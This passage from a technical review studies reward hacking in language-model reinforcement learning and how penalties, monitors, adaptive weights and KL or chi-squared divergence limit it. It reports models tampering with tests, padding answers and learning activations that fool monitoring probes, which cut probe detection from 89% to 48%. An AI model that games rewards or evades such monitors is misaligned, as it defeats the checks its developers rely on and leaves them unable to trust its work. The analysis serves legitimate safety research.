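A higher ratio of average penalty to average ordinary reward in the first 20 steps went with less gaming (r = −0.65). This is strong evidence that a monitor needs to have a substantial effect on the reward, but weaker evidence about the size of the penalty, because the correlation combines the effects of severity and detection. Almost no answers are gamed in those steps, so the ratio mostly measures how much the monitor takes from honest ones. At a solve rate of 20%, the ordinary reward averages about 1.1. A penalty of 3.0 with the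 standard probe takes about 0.29 from the average honest answer, a ratio of roughly 0.26. Doubling the penalty raises the ratio to 0.52. Keeping the penalty at 3.0 but using the lenient threshold raises the ratio to about 1.1 and also catches more gaming.

Wong and colleagues also tracked representation drift, the change in a monitoring probe's score when it reads the trained model's activations instead of the original model's for the same answer. Negative drift means that training has made the answer look more innocent to the probe. Higher ratios went with more negative drift, but the relationship was weak (r = −0.24). In a straight-line fit, the ratio would account for only about 6% of the variation in drift, compared with 42% of the variation in gaming.

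Drift can occur even when there is no gaming to hide. In one run with the lenient threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. The model never gamed, but it learned to produce activations that the probe scored lower. By the end, false alarms had almost disappeared, which made the run look like a success. But the probe's detection rate on a fixed set of gamed answers had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of any tampering the model discovered later.

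The Qwen judge's accuracy also fell, by 43% in the first three runs against it. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges that the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. More capable judges held up better. The model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with the Qwen judge, even though the two judges had performed similarly beforehand. If a penalty isn't working, a developer may therefore gain more from a better monitor than from a larger penalty.

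Wong and colleagues were more optimistic in earlier reports. In their preliminary results from December 2025, with three runs per setting, a penalty using a probe prevented gaming in all three. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a version for the 2026 ICLR conference, concluded that the best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in gaming. The fuller study from November 2026 emphasises that no method removed gaming completely without reducing performance.

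The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions. The early probe was trained on examples of the same kind of tampering it was meant to detect, whereas the later study's standard probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. When the later study trained a probe on tampering from its own task, that probe also suppressed gaming. It still drifted substantially whenever the run differed from those its training examples came from, so the early success may have depended on good training data and hidden the fact that the probe was weakening.

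### Making honest work pay more

Wong and colleagues also kept the penalty the same and changed the net gain from gaming by using easier problems. The payoff from tampering stayed at 3.5, but the honest reward rose. The table gives the figures at the start of training, including the penalty the Qwen judge would need, assuming every failed program compiled.

| Problem set | Initial solve rate | Honest reward | Net gain from gaming | Break-even penalty, Qwen judge |
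|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 1.10 | 2.40 | 3.8 |
| Medium | 38% | 1.64 | 1.86 | 2.9 |
| Easy | 49% | 1.97 | 1.53 | 2.4 |

By this estimate, a penalty of 3.0 is too small at the start on the hard set but large enough on the other two. Models trained on easier problems did game less often, with or without a monitor. Without a monitor, every run on the hard set ended in gaming, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set, where gaming began about 70 steps later on average.

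Without monitoring, tampering on the easy set still earned about 1.5 more than an honest attempt, so the break-even condition predicts that gaming would eventually take over in every run. But Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change.

GRPO may explain part of this. Suppose one answer in a group of sixteen tampers. If all the honest attempts fail, the tampered answer has an advantage of +3.87. If seven of them succeed, its advantage is +1, and if all fifteen succeed, it is zero. On easy problems, the first rare cases of tampering are therefore reinforced much less, and honest solutions improve in the meantime. Easier problems may differ in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the honest reward.

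The improved designs for the other two tasks used the same idea, along with lower thresholds and either a better judge or, for probes, screening. In the medical task, these changes reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and each change contributed. In the biography task, gaming meant padding the text with invented facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. Without the changes, neither monitor had reduced it.

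### A payoff that stays the same

None of the three studies varied the payoff from gaming while keeping the same penalty rule, so their results support fixed and payoff-scaled penalties equally. The score-scaled penalties don't test the effect of payoff either. In *hacktrace*, for example, every program that passed the tests received the same reward, regardless of how suspicious the probe rated it.

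The experiments with different weights provide some indirect evidence. Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation, doubling the penalty has the same effect on the advantages as halving every other reward. The failure of a 1.5 penalty in the coding task thus implies that a penalty of 3.0 would also have failed if Wong and colleagues had doubled all the task's rewards. So when a developer scales up all the rewards, the penalty has to grow by the same factor. But this scaling also raises the reward for honest work, so it doesn't test a task where gaming earns far more on some problems than on others while honest work earns the same.

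The penalty in the biography task comes closest to one that scales with the payoff. Wong and colleagues set it equal to the sum of the scores for correctness, detail and quality. If they used the scores that each flagged biography had earned, a higher-scoring answer lost more, much as it would under forfeiture. They didn't compare this penalty with a fixed one. Gamed biographies also had similar detail and correctness scores by definition, since an answer counted as gamed only if it scored above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for correctness.

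This task does illustrate the main weakness of forfeiture. Biographies from the model trained without a monitor earned 2.42 on average, compared with 1.26 before training. As gaming spread, the probe caught only about 30% of it. Even if every caught biography had lost its whole reward, gaming would still have earned about 1.69 on average. To lower that average to 1.26, the penalty would have had to be about 1.6 times the reward, ignoring false alarms.

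## Do penalties that adjust during training work better than fixed ones?

The penalties in those experiments followed the same rule throughout training. But the break-even penalty shifts as the model and the monitor's accuracy change. Adjusting the penalty during training could bring it to the right size, or cover kinds of gaming that nobody foresaw. Few experiments compare adaptive penalties with well-chosen fixed ones, so it is hard to say whether adaptive penalties work better.

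### A weight that follows the amount of gaming

The usual method comes from constrained optimisation. The developer sets a ceiling ε on gaming, and after each round of training the program changes the penalty λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + s(G − ε)),

where G is the measured amount of gaming and s sets how fast the penalty reacts. The penalty rises while gaming is above the ceiling and relaxes while it is below. In effect, λ is a running estimate of the Lagrange multiplier that the theory of exact penalties requires.

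Suppose the coding model initially tampers in 5% of its answers, the monitor makes no errors, and the ceiling is 10%. The break-even penalty then equals the net gain from gaming, 1.95. Let s be 5, and suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of tampering by e^(1.95 − λ), a simpler update than GRPO's.

| Round | Gaming measured | Penalty λ | Gaming after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0 | 27.0% |
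| 2 | 27.0% | 0.85 | 52.6% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 2.98 | 28.4% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 3.90 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 3.67 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 2.24 | 0.1% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| 13 | 4.0% | 0 | 22.6% |
| 14 | 22.6% | 0.63 | 52.2% |

The penalty lags behind the gaming. Gaming peaks while the penalty is still 0.85, and by the time the penalty reaches 3.90, gaming is already falling fast. The penalty stays above break-even until round 8, long after it has suppressed the gaming, and then falls so low that gaming returns. The cycle repeats about every 12 rounds. In real training, gaming would probably return more slowly, because a model seldom samples behaviour that has a probability of 0.1%.

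Over one cycle, gaming averages 9.6% and the penalty averages 1.95, which is the break-even value. The adaptive rule reaches this value without anyone measuring the payoff or the solve rate, but only on average. A fixed penalty of 3.0 would have cut gaming from 5% to below 0.1% in four rounds. But if the net gain from gaming had been 4 instead of 1.95, the fixed penalty would have failed, while the adaptive one would have kept rising.

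A larger s limits gaming but makes the penalty react more to chance. With s = 1, gaming reaches 92% before the penalty passes break-even, while with s = 20 it peaks at about 27%. If the program estimates a 10% gaming rate from 100 answers, the standard error is 3 percentage points. An error of that size moves the penalty by 0.6 when s = 20, compared with 0.15 when s = 5. Adding a term that depends only on the current excess, like the squared penalty that Belouadah and colleagues combine with a multiplier, should reduce these swings.

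An adaptive penalty rises when tampering earns more. If tampering started to earn 7 instead of 3.5, λ would rise until it averaged 5.45. But at any given time, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every flagged answer. Suppose tampering earns 3.5 on half the problems and 35 on the other half. The penalty then has to reach about 33 to hold overall gaming at the ceiling, and an honest answer flagged by mistake loses the same amount. A payoff-scaled penalty would subtract much less from that answer.

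The rule also depends on measuring gaming correctly. If the monitor flags 10% of honest answers and the ceiling is 5%, λ rises by 0.25 every round even when the model never games. Monitor evasion causes the opposite error. If the detection rate falls to 30%, with no false alarms, a gaming rate of 25% is measured as 7.5%. That is under the 10% ceiling, so the rule lowers the penalty even though the break-even penalty has risen from 1.95 to 6.5. A developer who knew the monitor's error rates could correct the estimate, but would need fresh hand-labelled answers as those rates changed.

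Another problem is that λ keeps rising while gaming persists, even when a larger penalty has no more effect, for example because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With s = 5 and a ceiling of 10%, λ can fall by at most 0.5 a round, so a penalty that had climbed to 30 would take at least 56 rounds to return to 1.95.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared an adaptive weight directly with a fixed one. They started with models already trained with a learned reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They reconstructed the reward by comparing each model's answers from before and after that training, then split it into features such as padding or stock refusal phrases. They counted a feature as gaming if it made an unusually large contribution to the reward of known gamed answers, and then trained the models again in several ways. One method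 ignored the gaming features' contribution to the reward. Another subtracted that contribution, multiplied by a fixed strength. A third adjusted the strength with the rule above, using a ceiling of 10% to 20% of the original contribution.

| | Before repair | Features ignored | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between learned and true reward | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
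| Rate of answers both longer and worse | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Win rate at equal length | 50.0% | 63.5% | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

Beigi and colleagues found that the fixed and adaptive versions performed about equally well. The published figures have no margins of error, so the small differences could be due to chance. They say the adaptive version has the advantage that nobody has to tune the penalty's strength by hand, although somebody still has to choose the ceiling on gaming and how quickly the penalty reacts. They also say it is guaranteed to keep gaming below the ceiling once training converges. The trace above doesn't converge, and even if it did, the guarantee would cover only the features they identified.

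Both versions subtract more when the gaming features contributed more, so both are a kind of payoff-scaled penalty. The experiment is unusual because the payoff from gaming varied between answers. Subtracting the contribution worked better than ignoring it, which resembles the difference between taking away more than the payoff and taking away only the payoff. But no version subtracted the same amount from every gamed answer, so the experiment doesn't show that scaling helped.

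### Penalties for newly discovered gaming

Adjusting the weight changes the penalty only for behaviour that the monitor already checks for. Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keeps the weight fixed and changes the list of behaviours instead.

Every five training steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, looks for new flaws in 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups. It can propose a penalty only if it finds evidence in at least two groups. A second pass rejects the proposal if an existing penalty already covers the behaviour, and the list gains at most one penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every answer against the whole list, and each flaw it finds lowers that answer's reward by 0.5. If none of the answers sampled in a step trigger a penalty, the program removes it, but a later proposal can bring it back.

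Each listed flaw deducts 0.5, so an answer with four loses 2.0. The total deduction can therefore grow during training even though the weight stays fixed. It isn't directly tied to how much the flaws raised the reward model's score, because the deduction for each flaw is the same regardless of that gain.

The experiments trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps as a counsellor or short-story writer. Separate benchmarks, scored by a language model, measured quality. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

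| | Counselling, best | Counselling, steps 150–200 | Stories, best | Stories, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the quality of the answers fell. With Dynalize, the score ended lower but quality ended higher, though it still fell slightly after its peak. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found its advantage to be at least as large. The counselling comparison used one run of each kind.

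Many of the flaws were harmless on their own and became a problem because the model used them so often. In training with the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until step 47, almost a quarter of the way through training, when the list gained a penalty that explicitly mentioned openings such as "Okay, so".

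The paper acknowledges that Dynalize can't prevent gaming before it appears, because it has to find the gaming in the model's own answers. The sampling rule can delay detection further. If a flaw occurs independently in 1% of answers, the chance that it appears in two or more of the 16 groups at a given check is about 4%. At a rate of 5% the chance is 47%, and at 10% it is 84%. GLM 5.2 then has to notice the flaw, and the new penalty applies only from a later batch because training continues in the meantime. A rare but serious kind of gaming, such as deleting test files, could go unpenalised for a long time.

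Removing penalties, like relaxing λ, risks oscillation. A penalty may drop off the list because it is working, which restores the incentive to game. In the story-writing run, a penalty for padding was added at step 25, removed, and added again at step 45. Suppose a penalised flaw still occurs in 0.5% of answers, and the program checks all 512 answers in each step. The chance of finding none in any one step is about 8%, so the penalty would probably be gone within 20 steps. Keeping it on the list would avoid this, but would require more checks and produce more false alarms.

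The experiments compared Dynalize only with training that had no penalties, so they can't separate the benefit of discovering penalties during training from the benefit of penalising bad style at all. A direct test would start a new run with all 20 penalties from the counselling run in place. If that did as well or better, the value of the method would lie in writing the list, and the list wouldn't need to change during training.

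There is indirect evidence that a fixed list would sometimes not be enough. The researchers retrained the counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that favoured answers without the listed flaws. The new reward model was still easy to game, and the penalties Dynalize found with it were mostly different from the original ones, so a list from the first run would have missed much of the gaming in the second. When they instead kept the reward model and trained on longer conversations, some of the same flaws came back, so part of the old list would have been useful.

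### The economics of repeat offences

Most legal systems punish repeat offenders more severely, but economists have had trouble explaining why this should deter crime better than equal punishments. A 1991 model by Polinsky and Rubinfeld offers one explanation. The government in the model can't observe an offender's illicit gain, but a repeat offense suggests that the gain is high, so a larger fine may be needed. Similarly, repeated tampering on the same kind of problem during training could show that the payoff there exceeds the current penalty, which is a reason to raise the penalty for those problems. A developer who could observe the payoff could raise the penalty without waiting for repeated tampering.

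Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, reaches the opposite conclusion for people who can pay only a limited total in fines. In the model, they can commit an offence in each of two periods and gain the same amount each time. The government can deter them at the lowest possible detection rate by taking all their wealth for the first offence and nothing for the second.

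With b = 1 and W = 5, fines of 5 and then 0 deter both offences if the detection rate is at least 25%. Equal fines of 2.5 require 40%, and fines of 2 and then 3 require 50%. A person pays the second fine only after being caught twice, so money reserved for it deters less. Under the first scheme, someone caught once can offend again without being fined, but that prospect isn't enough to make the first offence worthwhile.

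A reward clip limits the total penalty for an episode in much the same way, so Emons's argument favours applying the whole amount to the first violation. But Emons notes that anyone the first fine doesn't deter will also commit the second offence. A language model always has some probability of tampering, and once it had tampered, nothing would discourage it from tampering again in the same episode.

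Accidental offences can reverse the result. Emons (2007), in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, assumes that law-abiding people sometimes offend by accident. Fines should then fall with each repeat offence if the crime's benefit is small, and rise if it is large. Rising fines make honesty more attractive because honest people seldom offend twice by accident.

False alarms are the equivalent in training. Suppose an episode contains two chances to tamper, each with a net gain of 1.95, and the 90% monitor makes independent errors. A fixed penalty of 2.44 per flag cancels the gain from tampering and lowers the reward for an honest episode by 0.49 on average. A penalty only for episodes with two flags would have to be 24.4 to cancel the gain from tampering once, but it would lower the reward for an honest episode by just 0.24 on average, because two false alarms occur in only 1% of honest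 episodes.

This benefit depends on the monitor's errors being independent. If an honest episode with one false alarm had a 50% chance of a second, the two-flag penalty would have to be about 49, and would reduce the reward of honest episodes by an average of 2.4. Real monitors tend to repeat their mistakes, so escalation could easily do more harm than a fixed penalty. A two-flag penalty of 4.9 would be too low, because tampering once would still gain about 1.6, even though tampering twice would be no better than honesty.

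Other arguments depend on whether an enforcer keeps its word. Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, finds that if the benefit or harm from the crime is too large, a government that profits from fines wouldn't actually let a second offence go free, and equal fines are best. Buehler and Eschenbaum (2020), in *Explaining escalating prices and fines*, find that rising fines are optimal when the enforcer can't commit in advance and gives offenders' gains less than full weight. Neither problem applies naturally to training, where the developer can write the whole penalty schedule into the program and collects nothing from the penalties.

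### What counts as a repetition?

All these models follow one person with a record, and language-model training has no obvious equivalent. If the program counted every violation against the model as a whole, almost all would be repeats. At a tampering rate of 1% and 512 answers a step, the count would pass 1,000 in 200 steps, and the penalty would keep rising even if the model had nearly stopped tampering. A monitor with a 10% false-positive rate would add about 51 false alarms a step to the count. Letting old violations expire would fix this, but the penalty would then work much like the adaptive weight above.

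Counting by prompt has a different problem, which is that the answers in a GRPO group come in no meaningful order. If three answers tamper in the same way and the program gives them penalties of 1, 2 and 3, the update treats an arbitrary order as a difference in quality. The program could count across separate visits to the prompt, but by the next visit the model has different weights and no memory of the first.

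Violations are most naturally counted within a long episode. The actions happen in order and the agent's earlier tampering usually remains in its context, so training can link a second violation to a larger penalty. None of the penalty studies described so far includes a training experiment of this kind, and most of them score single answers.

### Escalation among artificial agents

The closest evidence comes from simulations in which the penalty was a loss of reputation instead of a deduction from a training reward. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had language-model agents compete as social media marketers, chatbot services or fishing businesses. Agents could report rivals for breaking the rules, and a confirmed report removed the rival. Some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. To limit this, the system weighted each agent's reports by its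 reputation.

One design subtracted the same amount of credit for every false report. Another subtracted k for the first, 2k for the second, 3k for the third and so on. The table shows an agent's reputation, which starts at 0.67, after several false reports and no accurate ones.

| False reports | Flat, weight 1 | Flat, weight 3 | Escalating, k = 1 | Escalating, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
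| 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The theoretical case for escalating penalties is that an agent can't keep making up for false reports with accurate ones. If it files 300 reports and wants to keep its starting reputation, it can make about 100 of them false under the flat weight of 1, 43 under the flat weight of 3, and roughly 10 under the escalating design with k = 3.

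In the simulations, escalation with k = 3 beat the flat weight of 1 in 10 of 12 settings, measured by how much better than chance the system removed rule-breakers and spared the rest. But the escalating design is also harsher from the first false report on, so its advantage could come from larger penalties rather than from escalation itself. The flat weight of 3 starts with the same penalty and would have made a better comparison, but Ye and Steinhardt analysed it without simulating it.

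They also varied k and ran each setting four times. The figures below are for three of the nine settings. A value of 1 means no better than chance.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, agents fine-tuned on bad data | 1.97 | 3.40 | 2.83 | 2.03 |
| Chatbots, agents prompted to be aggressive | 4.43 | 3.13 | 6.61 | 3.64 |
| Fishing, agents prompted to abuse reports | 1.65 | 1.84 | 1.20 | 1.72 |

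A factor of 3 was best in six of the nine settings and a factor of 1 was never best, but scores didn't rise steadily with the factor. A factor of 7 beat a factor of 1 in only four settings. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the isolated high scores to chance. That is plausible, because the marketing score for a factor of 3 was 3.40 here but 2.76 in their main experiment, which used eight runs. Penalties escalate under all four factors, so this test compares how steeply they rise and can't show whether escalation itself helps.

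The penalties reduced the influence of unreliable reporters instead of training the agents. That reduction would help even if no agent changed its behaviour in response.

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designed a similar system for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, with sanctions rising from warnings to limits on activity, suspension and finally a ban. Johnson simulated two scenarios 30 times each, with 100 agents and 500 rounds per run. No agent accumulated enough violations to receive even the lowest sanction, so removing the sanctions changed none of the results. Yet the paper also reports wrongful sanction rates of 3.3% in one scenario and 6.8% in the other, which contradicts its statement that no sanctions occurred. Johnson suggests that the thresholds may have been too lenient, or that lower voting weights had already contained the bad agents. Johnson doesn't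 expect repeated sanctions alone to deter an agent that forgets earlier ones, so the system enforces sanctions by restricting what the agent can do.

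## What can be done about gaming that no monitor flags?

Every penalty described so far, fixed or adaptive, depends on a monitor. If the monitor never flags one style of tampering, even a penalty a million times the reward has no effect on it. Screening and gating fail for the same reason. Without a monitor, a developer can still penalise any departure from the model's original behaviour or cap the reward for each answer. Both methods can also hold back honest learning, because neither distinguishes gaming from a new skill.

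### Penalising distance from the original model

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the original model writes answer y with probability π₀(y) and the trained model writes it with probability π(y), then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the original seldom wrote. The developer picks a coefficient β and trains the model to maximise

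average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

The idea came from control theory, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). It is a key part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a learned reward model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective. Moving a little probability onto answer y changes the average reward in proportion to r(y), and the penalty in proportion to β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). At the optimum, no shift of probability from one answer to another can help, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

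π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose every honest answer earns the same reward and every gamed answer earns Δr more. Dividing the formula for gaming by the formula for honesty gives

odds of gaming after training = original odds × exp(Δr/β).

If the original model games 1 answer in 10,000, the gain from gaming is 1, and β is 0.1, then the odds of gaming rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. They go from 1 to 9,999 to about 2.2 to 1, so the best policy games 69% of the time. At that rate, the KL term subtracts 0.88 from the reward for each gamed answer and adds 0.12 to the reward for each honest one, which makes the two equally rewarding.

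If the gain doubles to 2 while β stays at 0.1, the gaming rate exceeds 99.99%. Doubling β to 0.2 brings the rate back to 69%, because it depends only on Δr/β. So β has to grow in proportion to the net gain from gaming to hold the rate constant. But unlike a payoff-scaled penalty, β usually has one value for the whole run, so if gaming earns ten times as much on one kind of problem, β has to be ten times as large on all of them.

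A larger β also slows the learning of honest behaviour. The table shows how common a behaviour becomes if its reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, depending on how common it was in the original model.

| β | Starts at 0.01% | Starts at 1% | Starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 60% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 6.9% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 40% |

With β at 0.2, gaming that starts at 0.01% stays rare, while an honest method that starts at 20% takes over. But an honest method that started at 0.01% would stay as rare as the gaming, so the penalty suits tasks where the model already has the useful skill and rarely games the reward.

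When gaming and honest success earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of gaming to honest success stays the same. *Wrong the Same Way* calls this filtering, because training moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones without changing the mix of accepted answers. Suppose the original model in the coding task tampers in 0.01% of its answers to a problem and solves it in 20%. The best policy would then tamper about once for every 2,000 real solutions, at any β. On a problem the model never solves, tampering earns 3.0 more than an honest failure, so with β at 0.1 the best policy would tamper in almost every answer.

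Real training can end up far from this ideal, because learning about one problem changes the model's answers to others. In the shared-answer experiment from *Wrong the Same Way*, filtering would have kept wrong answers at 12.8% of accepted answers. With training, their share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% and varied widely between runs.

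*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees a low rate of gaming only if the original model seldom games and the total divergence is small. A weak penalty can still prevent complete collapse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a setting where the checker favours wrong answers over right ones, and finds that any penalty weight β above zero preserves some right answers, though their share approaches zero as β does.

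The penalty also has to be implemented correctly. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a simple but incorrect way of estimating the penalty's gradient that doesn't enforce the penalty at all, however large β is.

### What the KL penalty costs in practice

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with either an exact rule or a language model judge grading the answers. The judge saw the correct answer but was easy to fool, and training without a penalty taught the model to add brackets and HTML tags that raised its score. The table gives accuracy on test problems. Before training, accuracy was 3.0% for the smaller model and 37.5%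 for the larger.

| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the exact rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and brought no benefit. With the judge, the larger model was useful with the penalty and ruined without it. Only the smaller model had repeat runs, but the larger model's 54-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, which makes sense if the rule is hard to game. But Wong and colleagues' coding task also used a program to check answers, and the model gamed that check.

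The gradient penalty in the last row is a third remedy that needs no detector. It favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward, on the theory that gaming often exploits narrow quirks of the scoring. It did better than the KL penalty in all four columns. The theory assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour gaming that works reliably across many similar answers. Tampering with tests might be an example.

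Ackermann and colleagues also studied resetting, where the developer periodically replaces the original model in the KL formula with the current one. By the formula, two rounds of training with a reset between them have the same optimum as one round with half the β, so in the earlier example with β at 0.2, gaming would reach 1.5% after the first round and 69% after the second. In a summarisation task, however, resetting raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and lowering β alone didn't match this. They attribute the gain to flatter solutions, where the reward model was more accurate.

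### Rewards with heavy tails

The formula for the best policy fails if extremely high rewards are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the training reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x rises. The paper proved that if the reward has a heavy tail under the original model, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero.

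The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the chance of a reward above t to c/t. Since those rewards are all larger than t, the average rises by roughly c or more. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × ln(c / (t × original chance of exceeding t)),

which shrinks to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. The table works this out for c = 1. In the heavy-tailed case the original chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case it is e^(−t). The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, for the heavy tail.

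| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.000027 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy gives its usual answers except for one time in a million, when it gives an answer with an extremely high score. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. The developer sees a higher reward and almost no KL divergence, but the model is no more useful. Raising β doesn't help, because a policy with a higher threshold can have an even smaller divergence.

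The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises utility without limit. They think the errors are not independent of utility in practice, since other researchers have seen utility fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

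They found little sign of heavy tails in their own measurements. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each of two open reward models, and used one of those models to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. They also searched for sequences that scored unusually high. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The language model was very unlikely to write it, so producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases. The coding task can't fail this way because no answer can earn more than 3.5.

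### Why chi-squared divergence is stricter

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing KL with chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1).

If training makes an answer 100 times as common, chi-squared divergence weights it by 99, while KL divergence weights it by ln 100, or about 4.6. Chi-squared therefore penalises rare behaviour that becomes common much more heavily than KL does.

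They define a proxy reward by its correlation r with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour. Gaming, in their definition, means that optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the original policy's. They proved that a policy improves on the original if its value of

gain in average proxy reward − λ√χ²

is above zero, where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the original policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty, and doubling every reward doubles λ. The guarantee covers only policies that never do anything the original policy would never do.

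For a single choice between gaming and honesty, this penalty rises in a straight line with the gaming rate, so it has an all-or-nothing effect. If the original rate is p₀, the best policy keeps gaming at that rate when

λ > Δr × √(p₀(1 − p₀)),

and games every time when λ is smaller. With a gain of 1 and an original rate of 0.01%, the threshold is 0.01. It doubles when the gain doubles, so this penalty must grow with the payoff too.

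Its advantage is that it separates rare from common behaviour more sharply than a KL penalty does. If gaming starts at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the threshold falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Under a KL penalty, the β needed to hold gaming to 1% would fall only by half, from 0.22 to 0.11. An honest method that starts at 1% and also gains 1 takes over at any λ below about 0.1, so a λ of 0.05 would block the rare gaming but not that method. However, the same λ would also completely block an honest method that started at 0.01%.

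In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare a system with the original policy by the situations it reaches as well as its choice in each one. In their blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the original in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

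They tested both penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and cars trained on it blocked motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| | No penalty | Original policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
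|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Every penalised policy did far better than the unpenalised one. The large gains from the new penalty came mostly from comparing situations. In the chatbot test, where that makes no difference, chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The best coefficients were also picked by comparing true rewards, which a developer normally can't observe.

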